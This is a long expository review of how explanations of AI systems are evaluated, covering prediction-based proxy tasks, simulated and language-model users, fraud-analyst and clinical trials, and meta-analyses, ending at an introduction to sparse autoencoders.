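People preferred and trusted the AI with examples more when they had to predict its output, but the AI with ingredient lists more when they had to make the decision themselves. A developer who tested preferences only on the simplified prediction task would have chosen the version that most users of the real system liked less.

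That developer might still have made the better choice. Most people preferred the lists, but they overruled the AI's wrong recommendations more often when they had examples. So even on the real task, people's preferences were a poor guide to their performance.

Explanations of either kind seemed to help a little. People were right 46% of the time with no AI, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with explanations as well. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so people with explanations did about as well as if they had always copied it. The gain from 68% to 74% is also less certain than its p-value of .02 suggests, because the test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. If two answers by the same person had a correlation of just 0.02, the p-value would rise to about .06, above the usual cut-off of .05.

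### The mental-effort account

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to how hard people had to think. In the simplified task, participants had to study the explanations to predict what the AI would do, and they said the ingredient lists took more thought than the examples. They may have preferred the examples for that reason. In the real task, people could accept the recommendation and skip the explanation. The researchers suspect that people found the lists too demanding to check, so they relied on the AI instead. An explanation that took effort to follow may also have made the AI seem more competent.

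The researchers then asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to do the real task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, nine trusted them more and ten found them easier to understand, which is similar to the results from the simplified task. The researchers suggest that talking made people think about explanations they would otherwise have skipped. If so, thinking aloud, a common method for studying how people use a system, changes how they use it.

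This is weak support for the account. If 11 people chose at random, eight or more would pick the same side almost a quarter of the time, and graduate students may differ from crowdworkers in other ways. These participants also accepted wrong recommendations more often when the recommendations came with examples, the opposite of what happened online.

The reversal may have a simpler explanation. People who had to judge a plate's fat content may have found it useful to know that it held steak or cream cheese. People on the simplified task already knew the fat content, so a list of ingredients may have been less useful to them. The researchers asked about mental demand only in the simplified task, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

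A follow-up led by Buçinca, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), gives some indirect support to the idea that people accept advice to save effort. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but tasted similar. In some versions, they had to click to see the AI's suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it. Designs like these, which pushed people to think, reduced overreliance on the AI. However, the study didn't compare a simplified task with a real one.

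### How much the comparison proves

The reversal in preference probably isn't due to chance in small samples. The share of people who preferred examples differed by 25 percentage points between the two experiments, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Buçinca and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that they repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results. No other team seems to have published a repeat of the whole comparison.

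The evidence on performance is weaker because only six of the 24 recommendations were wrong, so each person saw about three wrong ones with each kind of explanation. The gap between 63% and 48% is about half a question per person, and the data are compatible with a true gap of 4 to 26 points. Across all the questions, the two kinds of explanation led to similar accuracy on the real task (about 74% and 73%) and on the simplified one (64% for both), so either experiment would have led to the same conclusion about overall accuracy.

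The two tasks did give different results on the questions the AI got wrong. The simplified task had roughly 550 answers to those questions for each kind of explanation, enough that a 15-point difference would very probably have shown up. But a correct answer on the simplified task meant predicting the AI's mistake, while on the real task it meant rejecting it.

Amarasinghe and colleagues cite these experiments as showing that performance on a prediction task doesn't predict whether explanations help with a real one. A single comparison between two kinds of explanation can't support a claim that strong. The "real" task was the decision the system was built for, but the participants were laypeople with nothing at stake, and the AI was simulated. A dietitian might check an ingredient list in a second, without the mental effort that is supposed to explain the result.

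Amarasinghe and colleagues have a better argument that doesn't depend on these data. They argue that people at work rarely have to predict a model's output, so being able to do so is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for making good decisions with its help. The apartment-price experiments support the point about sufficiency, since people could predict the two-feature model best but made no better use of its advice.

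### Training an algorithm to play the user

A cheaper test leaves people out and checks whether an explanation contains the information a user would need. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do this. Suppose the merchant in the fraud example wants analysts to be able to tell whether a payment's risk score would rise if the order were larger. The researchers first build a set of cases, each with a payment, its score, an explanation and the correct answer, which they get by running the model again on a larger order. They then train an algorithm to predict the correct answer on some of the cases and test it on the rest. They repeat this for each kind of explanation and for no explanation, and compare the results.

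They compared the algorithm with crowdworkers on two tasks, with 20 people per condition. In the first task, participants said whether a model's output would go up if one feature increased. In the second, they tried to detect whether someone had filled in missing values in the training data with an average, which can distort a model. One option was a GAM, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, and these curves serve as its explanation.

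| Task | What the user sees | Algorithm correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the output rise? | LIME | 99.7% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 46% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 49% |
| Were missing values filled in? | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48% |
| | Prediction only | 67.3% | 41% |

The algorithm identified the explanations that helped people on each task, and these differed between the two tasks. The result for the first task makes sense because LIME fits a simple linear model around one case, so its weights roughly show what happens when a feature increases. SHAP divides the prediction among the features, and a feature with a positive share can still lower the output when it increases.

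People did much worse than the algorithm even with the best explanations. With LIME, some learned how to answer the first task and others didn't. Small differences in the algorithm's results also didn't carry over to people. The algorithm scored almost five points higher with SHAP than with no explanation, while people with SHAP did slightly, but not significantly, worse than people without it. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to act only on large gaps. They also used the simulation to plan the experiment. The algorithm needed many cases to detect the filled-in values, so they showed people 1,000 cases at once as scatter plots.

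This kind of test is better suited to questions about the model than to decisions about the world. With enough training, an algorithm that decides whether payments are fraudulent would approach the ideal decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' argument, who gains nothing from any explanation. The test would then make every explanation look useless, including any that helped human analysts.

### Explanations as lessons

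An explanation can also give a simulated user the model's answer in code, as the highlighted full stops and commas did in the earlier example. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, prevent this by showing explanations only during training. They compare the simulated user to applicants who study a university's past admission decisions. If the committee also gave an informative explanation for each decision, applicants should get better at predicting future decisions that come without explanations.

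In their version, the committee is a "teacher" model and the applicant is a "student" model. The value of an explanation is the student's accuracy in predicting the teacher after training with explanations, minus its accuracy after training without them. Using models instead of people let the researchers train students on thousands of examples. An earlier experiment with people used only 16 or 32 examples, and the differences between most explanation methods were too small to detect.

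The result depends on how the student model uses the explanations. The researchers tested this on film reviews, where the explanations were phrases that people had highlighted as support for their verdicts. A student trained on 600 reviews without the highlights agreed with the human verdicts 75.5% of the time. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the highlighted words, agreement rose to 81.5%. When they instead trained it to reproduce the highlights as a second task, agreement was 75.2%, about the same as without the highlights.

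Pruthi and colleagues found moderate to high agreement between the rankings of automatic explanation methods obtained with different student models. LIME was among the least effective methods for text classification, although it had helped both people and the algorithm predict whether a model's output would rise. The researchers did not test whether human students would learn most from the same methods.

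### Predictions tested on people

In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to make predictions and then tested those predictions on people. They built explanations to be faithful, sparse, robust (similar for similar cases), or both sparse and robust. Some of the simulated users could process only limited information.

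The simulations suggested that different tasks need different explanations. A user checking whether a model used a forbidden feature needs a faithful explanation, because a sparse one may leave out a feature with a small influence. A user judging how the output would change in a new situation does better with a robust explanation that shows the main trend. Sparse explanations should help most when users are short of time.

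The researchers recruited 287 people for versions of these tasks about the health of fictional aliens, and 156 passed the comprehension checks. The simulations had predicted 17 differences. Seven were statistically significant among all participants, and none was significant in the opposite direction. None of the five predictions about working under time pressure held among all participants.

Seven out of 17 may be too low, because the study had a median of only ten people per condition and could easily have missed real differences. Nofshin and colleagues also report that 13 of the 17 held among the better-performing half of each group. That figure deserves less weight, because they selected those people using the same scores they then compared. They had also picked some of the test questions because the simulated users got them right only with the explanation that was expected to work best.

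The studies by Nofshin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues both compared simulated users with laypeople on simplified tasks, so even perfect agreement would not have shown that the simulations predict how professionals perform on real tasks. A merchant interested in fraud analysts would have to assume that the simulation predicts laypeople's results on the simplified task, and that those results predict the analysts' results on the job.

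### Language models as participants

A language model can read the instructions written for human participants and answer the same questions without special training. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) used seven language models to repeat an experiment in which people saw an AI's predictions and explanations about whether drivers were over the alcohol limit or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. The explanations either named a cause or described what would have changed the result. The best two models matched six of the original study's nine statistical conclusions. They did best at predicting the AI's output and worst at saying how confident they were. The original experiment might have been in their training data.

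*ConSim* (2025) uses language models to test explanations based on concepts, the broader themes that a classifier seems to have learned. A language model is given examples of the classifier's decisions, with explanations, and then predicts the classifier's decisions on new texts. Some of the same researchers re-examined the method a year later in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) and found two serious flaws. One is that the language model can often do well by ignoring the explanations and classifying the texts itself.

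They had balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong on half the texts. A language model that always gave the true answer would therefore score 0.5. Yet on several datasets, a language model that knew only the task and the names of the categories scored above 0.7. To reach 0.7, it must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

The same texts were presumably hard for the language model too. It could get much of the score without explanations, so they changed few of its answers. In a task about professions, one method described the concept for dentists with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", and another used "Scholarship" and "Professor". Both methods scored 0.712. Explanations made more difference when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, because the language model was less able to answer correctly without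 them.

*ConSim* tries to prevent this by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1", but that creates the second flaw. Poché and colleagues tested an empty explanation that only named the category, pairing "Class 1" with the concept "surgeon". It beat every real method because it gave the language model the label's meaning. Withholding explanations during the test, as Pruthi and colleagues do, doesn't help here, since the language model learns the meaning from the earlier examples. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an empty explanation as a check, using more cases that the classifier gets wrong, and trying several language models.

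### How well language models rank explanations

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* offers the broadest comparison so far. It tests 14 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on adaptations of five studies with people. It mainly examines whether the language models ranked the explanations in the same order as people did, rather than whether they got the same scores. Average agreement was 0.65 on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order).

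| What the explanations were for | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Persuading people to watch a recommended film | 0.76 |
| Teaching people a rule | 0.71 |
| Helping people use an AI's advice well | 0.67 |
| Helping people improve a model | 0.57 |
| Getting rejected loan applicants to act | 0.51 |

A language model can rank explanations in the same order as people do even if it is much more accurate than they are. Suppose analysts are right 74% of the time with explanation A and 70% with B, while a language model is right 90% and 85% of the time. Using the model's accuracy as an estimate of the analysts' gives a figure 16 points too high for A and 15 too high for B. These errors differ by one point, less than the four-point gap between the analysts' scores, so A still ranks first. If the model were right 92% of the time with B, the errors would be 16 and 22 points, and the order would reverse.

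The averages overstate how closely language models agree with people. The studies on teaching, using advice and improving a model each ranked only three conditions, and a random order of three has an even chance of scoring 0.5 or more. People's results also sometimes differed little between conditions. In the teaching study, their accuracy ranged only from 59.0% to 63.6%, so a language model that matches that order may be matching noise. The loan figure instead records whether language models were less willing to follow more demanding plans, as people had been. It doesn't compare the models' and people's ratings of the same plans.

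Language models reproduced the human order more often when people's results differed by more, so they are most dependable when a small experiment with people would also have found the answer. Newer language models were not consistently better stand-ins. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall agreement (0.88), ahead of GPT-5.5 (0.71). Claude Opus 4.8 matched people exactly on teaching and on using advice but scored −0.5 on improving a model, where the original participants were healthcare professionals. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* leaves out of its main results a second version of the advice study, which involved classifying short biographies. The language models did so well on that version unaided that explanations had little room to help, and this may happen on more tasks as language models improve.

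Studies outside research on explanations also give reasons for caution about simulated users. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, reworded questions slightly in ways that greatly changed their meaning. People and language models then gave notably different answers, even when the model was trained on data from psychology experiments. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept it from simulating them accurately.

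Schröder and colleagues conclude that researchers should check language models against people for every new application, which would remove much of the saving from using models instead of people. Social scientists have made such checks on a larger scale. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes one that compared language models' estimates with the results of 70 preregistered survey experiments. Five studies are too few to show for which kinds of explanation, task or user a language model can replace human participants.

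### What a failure can rule out

Most of these researchers want to use simulations to decide what to test on people, not to replace human testing. This works as long as explanations that do badly in simulation rarely turn out to be useful.

Baer and colleagues defend forward simulation as a "minimal requirement", arguing that explanations that can't help people predict a model in a simple, controlled setting are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This is reasonable if the explanation is supposed to help by teaching people how the model works. But it doesn't hold for Nguyen and colleagues' heatmaps that didn't depend on the classifier. An attribution could also help by making a fraud analyst look again at a shipping address, even if the analyst never learns to predict the score.

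A failure is therefore evidence only about the particular way an explanation is supposed to help. Suppose the merchant hopes analysts will learn from the explanation which changes would lower a payment's score. If a well-trained algorithm can't work that out from the explanation, the explanation probably lacks the information. Before concluding this, the merchant should check that the algorithm had enough examples and could read the explanation's format. A language model may fail because of a badly worded prompt, or succeed without using the explanation.

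Even an imperfect screen could save a lot of work. Suppose ten of the merchant's fifty versions would help analysts, and a simulation passes nine of those ten along with 16 of the 40 useless ones. The merchant could then skip testing the 25 rejected versions, which at 900 decisions each would save 22,500 expert decisions. But only nine of the 25 that passed would help, so a version that passed would still probably fail with analysts. Nobody has measured these pass rates for a real job like fraud review. The merchant could begin to estimate them by also testing a few rejected versions with analysts.

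## How much does one trial on a real task prove?

A merchant that tests explanations on its own fraud analysts, at their real job, doesn't have to guess whether results from laypeople or language models will carry over. But a second trial may give a different result. Jesus and colleagues, and later Amarasinghe and colleagues, tested the same three explanation methods on the same three analysts at the same merchant and came to different conclusions.

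### Two trials with the same analysts

In the 2021 trial, Jesus and colleagues had the analysts approve or block payments whose scores fell in the range where the model was unsure. Half of the payments were fraudulent. The analysts judged 200 payments with the data alone, 200 with the data and the model's score, and 300 with each explanation method. Each explanation listed the six features that most influenced the score, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it.

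In the 2022 trial, Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the same kind of explanation but restored the real fraud rate of 15% and used 500 payments in every arm. They also let the analysts pass difficult payments to a senior colleague and added two kinds of sham explanation. They measured the money lost through wrong decisions (*percent dollar regret*, where lower is better).

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per payment, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per payment, 2022 | Percent dollar regret, 2022 |
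|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 60 | 76.6% | 79 | 9.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 45 | 82.2% | 51 | 8.9 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 81.9% | 67 | 9.7 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 | 80.9% | 66 | 10.0 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 83.2% | 58 | 11.6 |
| Data, score and random features | | | 82.7% | 56 | 9.0 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | | | 81.2% | 62 | 9.7 |

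In 2021, the analysts were most accurate with the payment data alone. The score made them faster but cut their accuracy to 51%, about what they would have achieved by approving everything. Adding explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy. In 2022, the score made the analysts both faster and more accurate. Explanations did not improve their accuracy further, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed them down significantly. A merchant who knew only the 2021 results might decide never to show a score without an explanation, but the 2022 results alone would lead them to show the score by itself.

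The analysts' confidence was a poor guide to how well they decided. In 2022, they said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, yet they lost the most money with LIME. They were less confident with the sham explanations than with the real ones, so they could tell them apart, but their decisions were about as good with either.

### Counting the money

The full formula for percent dollar regret (PDR) is

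PDR = [sum over blocked honest payments of (β + δλ)v + sum over approved frauds of αv] / [sum over all honest payments of (1 + λ)v].

Here v is a payment's value. Amarasinghe and colleagues set λ, the customer's later spending as a multiple of v, to 3. They set β, the chance of losing the sale, to 0.5 and δ, the chance of losing the customer, to 0.1. They list α, the cost of an approved fraud, as −3 because it is a penalty, but it has to enter this formula as +3.

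Suppose an analyst reviews four payments:

| Payment | Truth | Decision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | Honest | Blocked | 0.8 × $500 = $400 |
| $60 | Honest | Approved | $0 |
| $40 | Fraud | Approved | 3 × $40 = $120 |
| $900 | Fraud | Passed to a senior colleague | $0, plus ten minutes |

Perfect decisions would have brought in 4 × ($500 + $60) = $2,240, so PDR is 520 / 2,240, or 23%. If the analyst had blocked the $60 payment and approved the $500 one, PDR would have been only 7.5% with the same number of mistakes. Also approving the $900 fraud would have raised PDR to 128%. PDR can exceed 100% because fraud can cost the merchant more than its honest customers bring in.

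Using PDR instead of accuracy changes how the 2022 results look. With 15% fraud, someone who approved every payment without checking it would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any arm. But if all payments had the same value, that person's PDR would be (0.15 × 3) / (0.85 × 4), or 13%, worse than any of the analysts' results.

PDR also fails to penalize analysts for referring payments to senior colleagues, because the researchers assumed that those colleagues always decide correctly. An analyst who referred every payment would have a PDR of zero, so the researchers also added ten minutes to the decision time for each payment referred. Analysts referred 5.9% of payments with the data alone and 2.2% with the score. Of the 28 seconds per payment that the score saved, about 22 came from referring fewer payments and only about six from deciding faster.

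The prices in the formula are partly guesses, so the researchers recalculated PDR with many other values. For example, they let a missed fraud cost anywhere from one to six times its value. None of the combinations produced a significant difference between arms.

The trial doesn't establish that explanations had no effect on the merchant's losses. If all payments had the same value, the difference in PDR between two arms of 500 payments would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. The researchers would have needed a difference of about four points to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is nearly half of the 8.9% that the analysts lost with the score alone. Payments of unequal value make the measure noisier, because a single large fraud can move an arm's result. All three explanation methods did slightly worse than the score alone, so a large benefit is unlikely. But a merchant would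 care about a saving of one point, and the trial was too small to detect that.

### Why the trials disagreed

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their results as dramatically different from the earlier ones and attribute the change to the more realistic design. This explanation is convincing for the score. Seeing it lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by 5.6 points in 2022, a gap that is probably too wide to be chance alone. The researchers suspect that the artificial fraud rate in 2021 misled the analysts.

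The two trials' results on explanations conflict less than they seem to. In 2021, accuracy was 8.7 points higher with SHAP than with the score alone. Even if every decision was independent, the data were compatible with anything from no gain to a gain of about 18 points. In 2022, the change was −0.3 points, and the data were compatible with anything from a five-point loss to a gain of more than four points. A true gain of three points would fit both trials. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the 2021 improvement from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not.

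The design also changed in several ways at once, so nobody can say which change mattered. The fraud rate, the option to pass on payments, the number of payments and the questions after each decision all differed, and the analysts had already taken part once. To find out whether the fraud rate was responsible, researchers would have to run the trial at 15% and at 50% with everything else unchanged.

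The 2022 trial still differed from ordinary work. One analyst said it was much less stressful than the job because there were fewer payments to review in the time allowed. Some analysts seem to have checked the values in the explanations against the payment record, which they might not have done with a real queue. If so, explanations might slow analysts less at work than they did in the trial. The researchers also treated any p-value below .10 as significant, and with this many comparisons, a few differences would probably fall below that threshold by chance.

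### Doctors and factory workers

US regulatory guidance has called for medical AI to come with explanations, partly so that clinicians can catch a model's errors. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea in a randomised trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023 and described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases with symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged two cases without AI, then three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had made systematically biased. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

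Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. Both groups saw predictions, so the difference between them shows the effect of adding explanations, which was a gain of about 1.5 points for the ordinary model and 2.3 for the biased one. The gain for the biased model was not statistically significant. The true effect could lie anywhere between −2.7 and 7.2 points, so the explanations might have undone more than half of the biased model's harm or made it slightly worse. Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand what kind of information an explanation gives, as well as the explanation itself.

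A trial on brain-wave recordings found a much bigger gain but can't show where the gain came from. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents a neural network that classifies possible seizure activity in intensive care patients by comparing each recording with typical past examples. Eight medical professionals, none of them experts in reading such recordings, classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart. A random half had the AI's help the first time, and the others had it the second time. Mean accuracy was 47% without the AI and 71% with it.

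With the AI's help, the participants saw the model's prediction and the most similar past example together, and nobody saw the prediction alone. Barnett and colleagues describe the model as performing at an expert's level, so non-experts could have improved a great deal just by copying its predictions. The researchers could easily have added a prediction-only arm by hiding the example. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the participants also did better than people in a previous study who used a similar black-box model. That comparison is weak because the two groups may have differed in skill or seen cases of different difficulty. The trial supports using the system, but it doesn't show that the system's interpretability helped.

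*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one study it describes, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose significantly with the prediction, from 82.5% to 87.7%, but adding the heatmap raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

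*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest positive results. It describes two preregistered experiments in which everyone saw the AI's score and a random half also saw a heatmap. In a Siemens factory, the workers on one shift each inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on defective and faultless products) was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with the heatmap added. In the other experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, and the heatmap raised balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. Both gains were significant, and neither the workers nor the radiologists took longer with the heatmap.

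The results of the trials that isolate the incremental effect cover a wide range:

| Task | Participants | Change in accuracy due to explanations (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud review, 2021 | 3 analysts | +5.5 to +8.7 |
| Fraud review, 2022 | The same 3 analysts | −1.3 to +1.0 |
| Respiratory failure, ordinary model | 457 clinicians | +1.5 |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | The same clinicians | +2.3 |
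| Brain scans | 35 neurosurgeons | +0.8 |
| Electronic products | 48 factory workers | +7.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 113 radiologists | +4.7 |

### What else can raise performance

People's performance can improve for reasons that have little to do with how well an explanation describes the model. One is persuasion. Suppose an AI recommends whether to approve or block each payment and is right a share a of the time. An explanation makes analysts follow its advice more often, by d percentage points, whether the advice is right or wrong. They gain d × a from following more good advice and lose d × (1 − a) from following more bad advice, so

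change in accuracy = d × (2a − 1).

If the AI is right 85% of the time and the explanation makes analysts follow its advice 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 7 points, even if they are no better at telling good advice from bad. In any trial where the AI is usually right, an explanation that only persuades will raise accuracy, which is why Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to the participants'.

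Researchers can look for persuasion by separating the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong. Senoner and colleagues did this, and their two groups behaved differently:

| | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 98.6% | 3.1% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% |
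| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1% | 49.2% |

With heatmaps, the factory workers followed more good advice and less bad advice, which is what explanations are supposed to achieve. The radiologists followed more good advice but also more bad advice, so their gain seems to come mostly from being persuaded to follow the AI more often, whether or not it was right. On these figures, heatmaps would make radiologists less accurate if the AI were right less than about 42% of the time. Accuracy that low is unlikely across a whole hospital but possible for a group of patients on whom the model does badly.

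Deliberately misleading explanations are a more serious case. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite Lakkaraju and Bastani's *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), which found that explanations can manipulate people into trusting biased models. Suppose the fraud model treats buyers from one district as suspect, but its explanation omits the district and names harmless-looking features common there. Analysts find this reasonable and follow the model's advice 10 percentage points more often. If the district accounts for 5% of payments and the model is right on only 40% of them, the analysts' accuracy there falls by 2 points. Elsewhere, the model is right 85% of the time, so their accuracy rises by 7 points. The merchant would see an overall gain of about 6.5 points and might adopt an explanation that hides discrimination. A trial could reveal the harm if the researchers reported that district's results separately,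 but they would first have to suspect a problem there.

The display can also help even if it doesn't show how the AI reached its score. A factory worker who spends five seconds on an image benefits from a mark where a part may be missing. Senoner and colleagues didn't include a sham heatmap, or one from a program that finds defects independently of the AI, so their trials can't show whether the heatmaps helped workers search the images or understand the model. In interviews after the 2022 fraud trial, an analyst suggested putting all the important information in one window to avoid scrolling. If a merchant did that only in the explanation arm, the analysts there might get faster because of the layout.

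The fraud trials also suggest that people's performance may hardly depend on what an explanation contains. Jesus and colleagues found that LIME and TreeInterpreter shared on average less than a quarter of the features they listed for the same payment. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and its most common feature appeared in about 90% of its explanations. Yet the analysts' accuracy with the two methods differed by only about two points in each trial, so we can't use such a trial to tell which method describes the model better.

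Results also depend on who the users are. Of the three fraud analysts, one said they ignored explanations that didn't make sense, while another read and double-checked them. With so few people, different analysts could have produced a different result. Barnett and colleagues deliberately recruited people who were not experts in brain-wave recordings, because the system is meant for staff without that training. Their result would therefore be a poor guide to how useful the system is to specialists.

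### Averages over many trials

Combining trials reduces the influence of any one set of users or cases. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the most relevant meta-analysis because it compares people who had an AI's prediction and an explanation with people who had only the prediction. Its data come from 27 articles on classification tasks, with 7,706 participants in this comparison. On average, explanations improved performance slightly. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly in their effects. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average may be smaller than the published one. An earlier meta-analysis of only nine articles found no effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's prediction.

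Other meta-analyses cover more broadly how well people and AI work together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference, and the researchers suggested that the field put less effort into studying them.

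Two years later, the same team reported a different result for explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), and this gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

The gain is measured against people with no AI, so it includes the benefit of the AI's answer and isn't evidence of what explanations add. The analysis also compares separate experiments. If researchers who included explanations also tended to use stronger AI systems or easier tasks, their participants would have gained more even if nobody read the explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and did not correct for how many they made. The 2024 analysis has a similar weakness, so its finding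 of no difference isn't strong evidence that explanations are useless.

Even a precise average may be a poor guide to the next trial's result. In the 2026 analysis, about 93% of the variation in the gain over people alone reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. If explanations raised accuracy by 6 points in half of all workplaces and lowered it by 4 in the rest, the average would be a gain of 1 point, which would be wrong for every workplace. The average is most useful as a starting expectation. A merchant who hears that a new method raised analysts' accuracy by 10 points should suspect that a repeat of the trial would show a smaller gain.

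### Carrying a result to another job

Changing the task can reverse a result even when everything else stays the same. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study in which people from the same pool used the same interface to judge different material, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
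| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People and AI together did better than either alone on the bird task, but on the hotel reviews people would have done better to copy the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The study varied the task rather than the explanation, but whether explanations help could easily depend on the same skill, since a person needs to know something about birds to notice a wrong reason for a label.

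A merchant with results from one task therefore needs a reason to expect the same results on another, and that reason has to concern what the people doing the other task lack. Guo and colleagues, for example, attribute the lack of benefit for the book and beer reviews to explanations that added almost nothing useful to what people had already taken from the text. On this account, heatmaps helped the Siemens workers because the workers were overlooking defects, and they might help other inspectors who overlook small faults. They would be less likely to help fraud analysts, who may already notice the same signs of fraud as the model. Amarasinghe and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why the score did not reduce the money lost in their trial.

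Supporters of task-based testing can accept that results often don't apply to other tasks, since they value a narrow result about the right task. Amarasinghe and colleagues go further and treat the disagreement between the fraud trials as a reason to make tests more realistic. They argue that if small departures from real work can change the conclusion, simpler tests, which depart from it much further, should be even less reliable. They also think researchers should design explanations for particular jobs instead of looking for general-purpose ones. The analysts, for instance, asked to see how accurate an explanation had been on earlier payments.

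The argument for realism has merit, but it also applies to Amarasinghe and colleagues' own trial. Their analysts were under less pressure than usual and, unlike at work, got no feedback on their mistakes. Either difference could have changed the result. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identified ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task, most of which concerned classification or prediction. Amarasinghe and colleagues propose giving analysts practice with each kind of explanation, followed by a performance review, and measuring only the decisions they make afterwards.

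A trial tests one combination of people, model, explanation and screen, so a merchant would also have to repeat it when any of these changes significantly. If the merchant retrains the model and it starts to make different mistakes, the old result may no longer hold, especially if the explanations had worked by persuading analysts to follow good advice. Repeating a full trial after every update would be impractical with three analysts. The merchant could instead keep hiding the explanation on a random tenth of payments, and compare the analysts' losses with and without it as the true outcomes come in.

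## Proxy scores and practical tests in language-model interpretability

A large language model learns its own features from text, whereas the merchant's staff chose the features in their fraud model. The language model turns each new text into long lists of numbers, and researchers then have to work out what the numbers mean. This work has become a large part of the field. In the papers Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, explanations based on concepts were the most common topic, at 31%, and that category includes work on a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Researchers at first judged sparse autoencoders mostly by computed scores. They ran few practical tests before 2025, and many of the results since then have been disappointing.

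### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model seems to store concepts as patterns across many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network trained to isolate these patterns.

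It takes in one token's activations, x, and converts them into a much longer list, h, which might have 65,000 entries. Each entry is a *unit*, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero for any given token. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few units that are still active:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)
x̂ = W₂h + b₂

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, the Ws and bs are numbers the autoencoder learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each unit adds its own fixed pattern to the rebuilt list when it is active. Researchers hope that each pattern corresponds to one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so that they can tell what the model is representing from which units are active.

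Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

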